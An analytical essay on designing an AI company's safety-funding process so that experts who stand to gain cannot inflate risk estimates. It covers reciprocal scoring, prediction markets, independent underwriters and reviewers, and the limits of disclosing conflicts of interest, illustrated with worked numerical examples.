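Experts who are rewarded for agreeing with each other can all exaggerate without conspiring, as long as each expects the others to exaggerate. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Whichever of these numbers they expect each other to give, none of them gains by answering differently.

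A small extension of Karger and colleagues' mathematical model shows how far a panel might exaggerate. An expert who believes the risk is p reports r, while the others report an average of m. The expert's payoff includes

B × r − α × (r − p)² − π × (r − m)²

Here α is how much the expert minds misreporting their own belief, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Karger and colleagues' model includes both. The added term, B × r, is what the expert gains from a bigger budget.

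If everyone else is honest, one interested expert exaggerates by B ÷ (2 × (α + π)), so a larger prize reduces the exaggeration. If the whole panel has the same interest and belief, each expert exaggerates by B ÷ (2 × α), regardless of the size of the prize. The table uses $100 for B, as in the earlier example of proportional funding, and $1,000 for α.

| Prize for matching (π) | One interested expert adds | Each member of an interested panel adds |
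|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 points | 5 points |
| $9,000 | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| $99,000 | 0.05 points | 5 points |

A larger prize keeps experts' estimates closer together, but it doesn't correct them if all the experts are exaggerating. Only the experts' own dislike of misreporting limits the exaggeration. The Bayesian truth serum has a similar weakness. If everyone gives the inflated answer and predicts that everyone else will, each expert scores zero, which is also the average score of an honest panel in the rule's basic version.

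Karger and colleagues' main defence is to include at least one forecaster whom the others know to be honest and hard-working. This works when forecasters win only if they all agree, because the others then have to match the honest one. It works much less well when the company scores forecasters against a median. If eight experts on a panel of nine report 6% and one reports 1%, the median is still 6%. Karger and colleagues also suggest hiding who is on each team and monitoring how people reason. Both would be hard among colleagues who have discussed the same plan for months.

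### The 2022 tournament and the 2026 panel

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030, paying participants for predicting one another's answers. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. The groups remained far apart despite the payments and months of discussion.

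People who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower estimates of the risk, possibly because they had better judgement. But superforecasters outscored the specialists mainly by predicting other superforecasters' answers, and they had debated many of those people before. A close-knit safety team could earn high scores in the same way.

Those forecasts date from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. For more recent estimates, the institute that ran the tournament surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from May and June 2026. Experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their median answers depended heavily on how quickly AI improves by 2030:

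| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If these experts are right, an AI company that used the slow-progress figure for 2030 when progress was rapid would underestimate its baseline risk by a factor of about 12.

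The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters gave it 70%, and the public gave it 35%. Experts thought that if it happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two expert figures gives about a 31% chance by 2035, so researchers may be able to judge this forecast fairly soon.

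They can judge the panel's forecasts of cybercrime even sooner. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. For 2028, the experts' median forecast was $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. But fraud can grow for many reasons, so losses of $50 billion wouldn't confirm what the same experts think about catastrophes.

Other surveys have produced much higher figures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study of 272 experts, reports at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas. That study counted far smaller losses as catastrophic, so the two surveys may disagree less than they appear to. A company would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe before using either figure in a funding formula.

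Asking experts to predict one another can also give managers a probability that none of the experts holds. The institute once asked its panel what share of panellists would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, then reported the answer as the chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed why these differ. Suppose you put the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and expect the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. Your probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 36%. The institute corrected its report, but defended asking questions that it could later score. titotal suggests also asking people for their own probability.

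### Betting inside the company

A prediction market lets employees buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, the market implies a 20% chance. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by trading until it moves, so other people have a reason to correct an exaggerated estimate.

Google has tried internal prediction markets twice. The first, Prophit, covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals and offered $10,000 in prizes each quarter. According to Asterisk, an analysis of its first two and a half years found that prices matched quite well how often events happened, and that they improved over time. In one case, a low price on hiring a senior executive by the company's deadline prompted managers to make "some hard decisions" and fill the post on time.

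However, employees were too optimistic about events that would be good for Google. The engineer who built the company's second market, Gleangen, found the same bias there. This bias could lead employees at an AI company to underestimate the chance that their own product would cause harm. Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another also tended to make similar bets, so a market may contain fewer independent opinions than traders.

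A team that wants funding could try to move the market price. If few people are trading, a few hundred dollars might raise an estimate from 1% to 3%, a small cost for a team seeking $3 million. Where employees bet play money for prizes, as they did on Gleangen, the team would give up only its chance of a prize. If many people are trading, others could profit by betting against the team. Abaluck suggests that AI companies give employees money that they must use for trading, which would make a market busier and harder to manipulate.

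More traders wouldn't solve the problem for a distant catastrophe. Suppose the market price implies a 3% chance that a harm will happen within ten years, and you know the chance is 1%. You can pay 97 cents for a share that pays $1 if the harm doesn't happen, which makes it worth 99 cents on average. Your expected gain is two cents over ten years, or about 0.2% a year, less than you could get from a savings account. Somebody who thinks the market's estimate is too low might win the bet and still not be paid, because the catastrophe could bankrupt the company that owes the money.

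Even a good market is useful only if managers act on its forecasts. Gleangen's creator also tried to start a market at Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, where engineers disagreed about which projects would do most to prevent collisions. A vice-president agreed that the forecasts would help divisions share safety information, but said his division wanted to restrict that information. Google's supply-chain managers mostly accepted that Gleangen would improve their forecasts for data centres, but they cared more about being able to explain and adjust the numbers, and about who was accountable for them.

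Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had launched an internal market with a "focus on decision-makers". A market like this would suit safety-funding questions such as whether a safeguard will be ready on time, what it will cost and how many attacks it will stop in its first year. The company could learn the answers soon enough to pay the winners.

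## How can a company divide the work so that interested experts do not set the numbers?

Payment rules and markets are meant to make interested experts report honestly. A company can also have someone else choose the numbers. But the people who know most about a weakness are often the ones who would receive the money to fix it. They may skew their estimates for that reason, but the company would lose their knowledge if it left them out.

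Ignorance can do more damage than shading. Suppose an engineer overstates a plan's effect on the yearly chance of harm by 0.2 percentage points on average, and is otherwise typically wrong by only 0.1 points. An outsider has no stake in the plan but is typically wrong by 0.4 points in one direction or the other. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared error, which equals

bias² + spread²

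This comes to 0.05 for the engineer and 0.16 for the outsider, so the company would do better to believe the engineer. The outsider is the better choice only if the engineer's bias is above about 0.39 points. For a $500 million harm, a bias that large would overstate savings by almost $2 million a year.

Senior managers are also outsiders in this sense. *Strategic Resource Allocation*, a paper on how firms fund new projects, compares managers who set the budget themselves with managers who let the project's staff decide, giving up control in return for more precise information. A company may be able to avoid some of that trade-off by having engineers supply the facts and other people turn them into probabilities.

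### Separating the story from the probability

Carpenter and colleagues propose a division of this kind for AI catastrophes. Their procedure has six steps:

1. An organising body, such as an insurer, a nonprofit or a government agency, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the story is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates of those.
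4. The organising body combines the figures into a new estimate of the overall risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

In one story by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars during the morning rush. Carpenter and colleagues then look for where someone could have changed the outcome. For example, someone could monitor AI systems for requests like the terrorist's, and security agencies could then check laboratories. If the underwriters priced the story with and without those measures, a company would have both the baseline risk and the residual risk.

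The model for this division of work is the US terrorism insurance exercise that includes the Atlanta car bomb. The Treasury specified the street corner, the size of the bomb, the wind and the area of contamination. The scenario has changed every year (Federal Register, 2026). Under the U.S. Treasury's *2026 TRIP Data Call Instructions* (2026), insurers also divide the total loss into six parts, which show how much policyholders, the insurer, the companies that insure the insurer, and the government programme would bear.

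The Treasury asks how large the loss would be, but not how likely the attack is. The exercise is a precedent for only half of what Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to do, probably the easier half. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers near an Atlanta street corner, but it has no similar list for most AI catastrophes.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that separating the people who write disaster stories from the underwriters who estimate the losses would restrain alarm. People who write about disasters may come to find them plausible, while underwriters can read the same story sceptically and give it a very low probability. The procedure also averages the estimates from successive rounds, which limits the effect of a single frightening story. If nine stories about one kind of risk have an average expected loss of $10 million a year and the underwriters estimate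 $110 million for a tenth, the average rises to $20 million. If the tenth story had instead come second, after a single estimate of $10 million, the average would have risen to $60 million.

However, the argument assumes that underwriters stay calm. In the mathematical model, underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets bigger, and the writers and underwriters work independently. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are as anxious as the writers, in which case a false alarm is most likely in the early rounds. Carpenter and colleagues haven't measured how real underwriters behave. Calm underwriters could also dismiss a real danger because they know little about AI.

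Inside a company, the writers could still choose stories that favour their own mitigation plans. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may prefer dramatic events or risks they understand well, and suggest using varied teams and auditing how those teams choose stories.

The writers may also influence how broadly the underwriters interpret a story. An attack on those exact subway cars on that exact morning has almost no chance of happening, so the story has to stand for a class of similar attacks. If the writers define the class, they can raise the baseline risk by including attacks on airports and stadiums, even if they don't set any probabilities themselves.

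Underwriters who don't receive mitigation money have no reason to inflate the risk, but they may also have little reason to work hard. An insurer that sells a policy loses money if its estimate is too low and may lose the customer if the estimate is too high. An underwriter who prices a story without selling a policy faces neither loss, so the remaining motives are professional pride, concern about the harm and whatever the company pays for accuracy.

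### Several versions of each plan

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham changed how it divided its development budget. Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described the new process in Harvard Business Review in 1998, and R&D Today summarises their account. Each project team drew up four versions of its project: the existing plan, one with more money, one with less, and one that would end the project while saving as much of its value as possible.

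Analysts then valued every version with a decision tree, a diagram of the possible outcomes with their chances and payoffs, and gave an upper and a lower value instead of a single figure. According to HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, the analysts were independent of the project teams. A panel of decision-makers debated the valuations until everyone accepted them. An internal consultancy group proposed which versions to fund only after that, so the panel could discuss the choice without reopening arguments about the values.

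This made cuts easier to defend. In an example from HSTalks, a project leader complains that cutting a project will cost the company $10 million in value, and the managers reply that spending the same money elsewhere will produce $15 million. That answer is convincing only if the same people valued both projects the same way.

The new portfolio was forecast to improve return on assets threefold, according to R&D Today. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) cites Sharpe's figure of a $2.6 billion increase in expected value, for an effort that cost several million dollars. Both results are forecasts, so they don't show that the drugs earned more. The optimizer's curse would also have made the new portfolio look better than it was. The 2013 article says it is very difficult to prove that good portfolio management improves a company's financial results.

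An AI company could ask its safety teams for several versions in the same way. Suppose the team behind the $3 million plan also describes a smaller and a larger one:

| Version | Cost | Cut in yearly chance of harm | Loss avoided | Mitigation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new plan | $0 | 0 points | $0 | $0 |
| Smaller | $1 million | 0.5 points | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Original | $3 million | 0.8 points | $4 million | $1 million |
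| Larger | $6 million | 1.1 points | $5.5 million | −$0.5 million |

Managers who saw only the original plan would fund it, since it is worth more than it costs. When they see the whole list, they choose the smaller version, because the original costs $2 million more and avoids only another $1.5 million in losses.

A team that wants the larger budget could understate the benefit of the smaller version. If it claimed that the $1 million version would cut the chance by only 0.3 points, that version's value would fall to $0.5 million and managers would choose the original, even if every figure for the original plan were honest. Managers therefore need independent analysts to value the versions the team doesn't want as carefully as the one it does, and to check whether the team has left out a cheaper version.

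The teams still have a reason to prepare well, because somebody will question their evidence before they get any money. The analysts gain nothing from either result, but they have to defend their figures to a panel and to engineers who know the subject better. Having to do so is probably a stronger motive than an underwriter has when pricing a story alone. It can also lead analysts to accept a team's figures to avoid an argument, especially if the meeting can't end until everyone agrees.

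Competition can make teams hide information from one another. If a team knows that a small change would make a rival's safeguard work better, it gains nothing by mentioning it. The company could reward teams for the results of the whole portfolio, but each team would then have less reason to investigate its own project thoroughly.

### Fixing the rule before the estimates arrive

Independent estimates won't help much if managers can change the rule after seeing them. A manager who dislikes a plan could raise the cut-off, leave out some of the losses or ask for another estimate. To prevent this, the company can write down in advance:

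- which harms and whose losses count
- the period that the estimates cover
- the cut-off or ranking method
- how many estimates it will collect, and how it will combine them
- who can overrule the result, and where they must record the reason

The company might let managers overrule the result but require them to fund any plan they add from a separate budget. They could then act on information the formula left out without taking money from a plan that had passed.

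A team that knows the funding rule in advance can also work out how much to exaggerate. For example, adding about 0.1 points would lift the $3 million plan from 0.5 to the cut-off. The company could make this harder by paying for a trial when an estimate is close to the cut-off. Suppose it funds plans outright only above 0.7 points and gives those between 0.5 and 0.7 a $200,000 trial. An expert who believes a plan would cut risk by 0.5 points would then have to add more than 0.2 to avoid the trial. An honest estimate would get the plan only a trial, which might show that the safeguard works less well than expected.

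A trial can't measure how often real attackers will try, so an expert who exaggerated the number of attackers could still pass. A trial also delays useful plans. If a plan would avoid $4 million in expected losses a year, waiting three months for results costs the company about $1 million.

Disinterested experts don't receive the mitigation funding, but a fixed rule assures them that nobody can quietly ignore their estimate. If they care about preventing the harm, that assurance may be enough to make them estimate carefully. If they don't, the company might still have to pay them for accuracy or have someone check their reasoning.

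### A reserve for harms without a plan

The funding rule gives nothing to a harm without a plan, so the company can set aside a reserve to study such harms. Businesses similarly use *strategic buckets* to reserve money for one type of project so that it doesn't have to compete with the others. *Strategic Resource Allocation* examines the value of these buckets.

If the company holds back $3 million as a reserve, it may have to refuse the $3 million plan and accept the $4 million in expected losses that the plan would have avoided. The reserve is worth having only if the harms it uncovers are serious enough to justify those losses. Nobody can know this beforehand, so managers have to use judgement to set the size of the reserve.

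The company also has to avoid giving the reserve to whoever describes the worst danger, because teams would then exaggerate dangers that nobody understood well enough to question. It could let anyone nominate a harm, pay a fixed $150,000 for each study, and assign the work to people other than the nominator. It could also carry unspent money into the next year, so that no one has to invent a use for it before the year ends.

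The nominator would then gain little by exaggerating, but would also have less reason to nominate anything. A small fixed reward for each nomination the company accepts might help. The people doing the study have a reason to be thorough because managers will use their findings, but they may also hope to run the project that follows. Once they have proposed a remedy, they have an interest in getting it funded, like any other team with a proposal, so someone else should estimate its value.

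### Who pays the outside reviewers

Outside reviewers don't receive the mitigation money, but they may depend on the company for their fees. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes this objection to proposals for private organisations to certify AI developers' safety. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire licensed private certifiers. Weil argues that if developers can choose among certifiers, the lenient ones will get the work. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks selling securities could choose an agency that would rate those securities highly.

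Tying funding to risk estimates makes it less obvious which way people will push the estimates. Managers who want to release a model may prefer a reviewer who finds little risk, while the safety team may recommend one likely to find a lot. The company should therefore let neither group choose the reviewer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors be required to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A company could start by having a board committee appoint the reviewer for a fixed term, at a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The contract should also let the reviewer publish, since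 a veto like the one Anthropic had over METR's review could discourage criticism even if the company never uses it.

Reviewers also need access to the underlying evidence, because a reviewer who sees only a safety team's summary may repeat any distortion in it and give it more authority. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information the company provides. Only at the highest could they rule out serious deception, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

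Weil would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that the reviewer is an insurer, which loses money when it misjudges a risk. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical goods, began in 1894 with support from fire insurers. They needed accurate assessments because they paid when buildings burned down.

An AI company could use the same motive to check an internal estimate by asking an insurer to quote a price for covering the harm with and without the mitigation plan. Suppose the insurer charges 30% more than the loss it expects. If it agreed with the experts in the $500 million example, it would quote $13 million without the plan and $7.8 million with it. Dividing the $5.2 million difference by 1.3 gives the $4 million in avoided losses. If the insurer offered only a small discount for the plan, managers would have reason to question the internal estimate.

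The comparison is rougher in practice because, as Weil notes, insurers charge extra when a risk is hard to assess. An insurer also can't pay for losses larger than its assets, so it has no more at stake in estimating those accurately than an auditor on a fee. Its quote could therefore help check the company's estimate of its own $500 million loss, but not the $50 billion of damage to other people unless somebody could insure it. Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks.

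### Why declaring an interest may not be enough

A simpler option would be to let interested experts keep estimating and ask them to declare their interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is part of almost every policy on conflicts of interest. In theory, managers who know that an engineer's team will receive the funding can adjust the engineer's estimate.

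*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. Participants estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had a better look at the jars. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high, and the researchers told only some participants about this. Disclosure made the advice more biased, and participants generally didn't discount it enough.

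Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. Some expect listeners to discount their advice, so they exaggerate more to compensate. Others feel freer to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines both explanations in further experiments, including one in which people estimated house prices.

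For example, suppose an engineer believes that a plan would cut the risk by 0.5 points but reports 0.7, and managers who don't know about the engineer's interest accept that figure. After declaring the interest, the engineer reports 0.9, and the managers subtract 0.1 to correct for it. They now believe 0.8, which is further from the engineer's real estimate than 0.7 was.

Disclosure helps in some experiments but not in others, and feedback, penalties and social norms might reduce the harm outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020) doubt the favourable results, arguing in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Managers get no such signal from an engineer who honestly overrates a favourite safeguard.

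Reputation may not solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse. They also suggest that disclosure may not need to be compulsory when advisers compete for clients, but a company where only two or three people understand a weakness has little such competition.

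A company should still record its experts' interests, but use the record to decide who makes the estimate, so that managers don't have to guess how much to adjust an estimate for bias. The record might also encourage some experts to avoid a conflict, for example by giving up any role in the project, if managers paid more attention to experts with nothing to declare. In accounting, regulators went further than disclosure and made firms separate auditing from consulting. Similarly, an AI company could refuse to hire a reviewer that sells the safeguards under review.

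### The $500 million example from start to finish

A company could combine these methods in one procedure. The table shows who would do each job and how they could still distort the result.

| Job | Who does it | Where shading is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Set the funding rule and the reserve | A board committee | It could leave out other people's losses to keep the risk low |
| Describe the harm, the evidence and several versions of the plan | The engineers who would receive the money | They could leave out a failed test or a cheaper version |
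| Correct the costs | Finance staff | The engineers could move some of the work into another team's budget |
| Estimate the loss and the chance of harm, with and without each version | A panel with no stake in the plan | Members could do a colleague a favour and expect one in return |
| Check the estimates | An outside reviewer chosen by the committee | The reviewer may want another contract |
| Apply the rule | Managers | They could overrule it or spend the reserve on something else |

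The company has to choose the panel carefully, because members of other safety teams know the subject but gain from a low estimate of this plan's value if they are competing for the same budget. The company could use engineers who have no application of their own that year, together with one or two outsiders, and pay them all in cash for the work. In a recorded meeting, the panel would question the people who wrote the plan. It would then make estimates, discuss them and revise them in the same way as the ransomware panel.

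Suppose the committee has decided to count only the company's own losses for this decision, and to fund whichever version has the highest positive mitigation value. The engineers submit the smaller, original and larger versions, but the company doesn't ask them for probabilities. Finance staff find that past safeguards cost 20% more than their teams predicted, so they raise all the costs by that amount. The panel accepts the $500 million loss and puts the yearly chance of harm at 1.8%, then estimates how much each version would cut it. The results are as follows:

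| Version | Corrected cost | Cut in yearly chance of harm | Loss avoided | Mitigation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | $1.2 million | 0.4 points | $2 million | $0.8 million |
| Original | $3.6 million | 0.7 points | $3.5 million | −$0.1 million |
| Larger | $7.2 million | 0.9 points | $4.5 million | −$2.7 million |

The outside reviewer thinks the smaller version would cut the chance by only 0.3 points. That would avoid $1.5 million in expected losses, still more than the smaller version's cost, so the company funds it. If the engineers had made the estimates themselves and proposed only the original plan, the company would have funded that plan instead.

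If everyone involved spends a total of 40 days on the procedure, at $2,000 a day, it costs $80,000 of their time. On the panel's figures, choosing the smaller version over the original is worth $0.9 million, which is much more than the procedure costs. For a $200,000 plan, the procedure would probably cost too much, and one independent estimate might be enough.

Counting losses outside the company would change the decision more than any of these checks would. With the $50 billion of outside damage included, the original plan avoids about $354 million in losses a year and the larger one about $455 million, so the company would fund the larger one. The company's board committee decides whether to include that damage, and it has its own reasons to want a lower figure.

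The engineers can still influence the result without giving any probabilities. Suppose they leave out a failed test of the smaller version that would have lowered the panel's estimate from 0.4 points to 0.2. At 0.2 points, that version would avoid only $1 million in losses, less than its corrected cost, and the company should have refused all three. The panel and the reviewer are unlikely to discover the omission from the team's summary, so both need access to the original test records.
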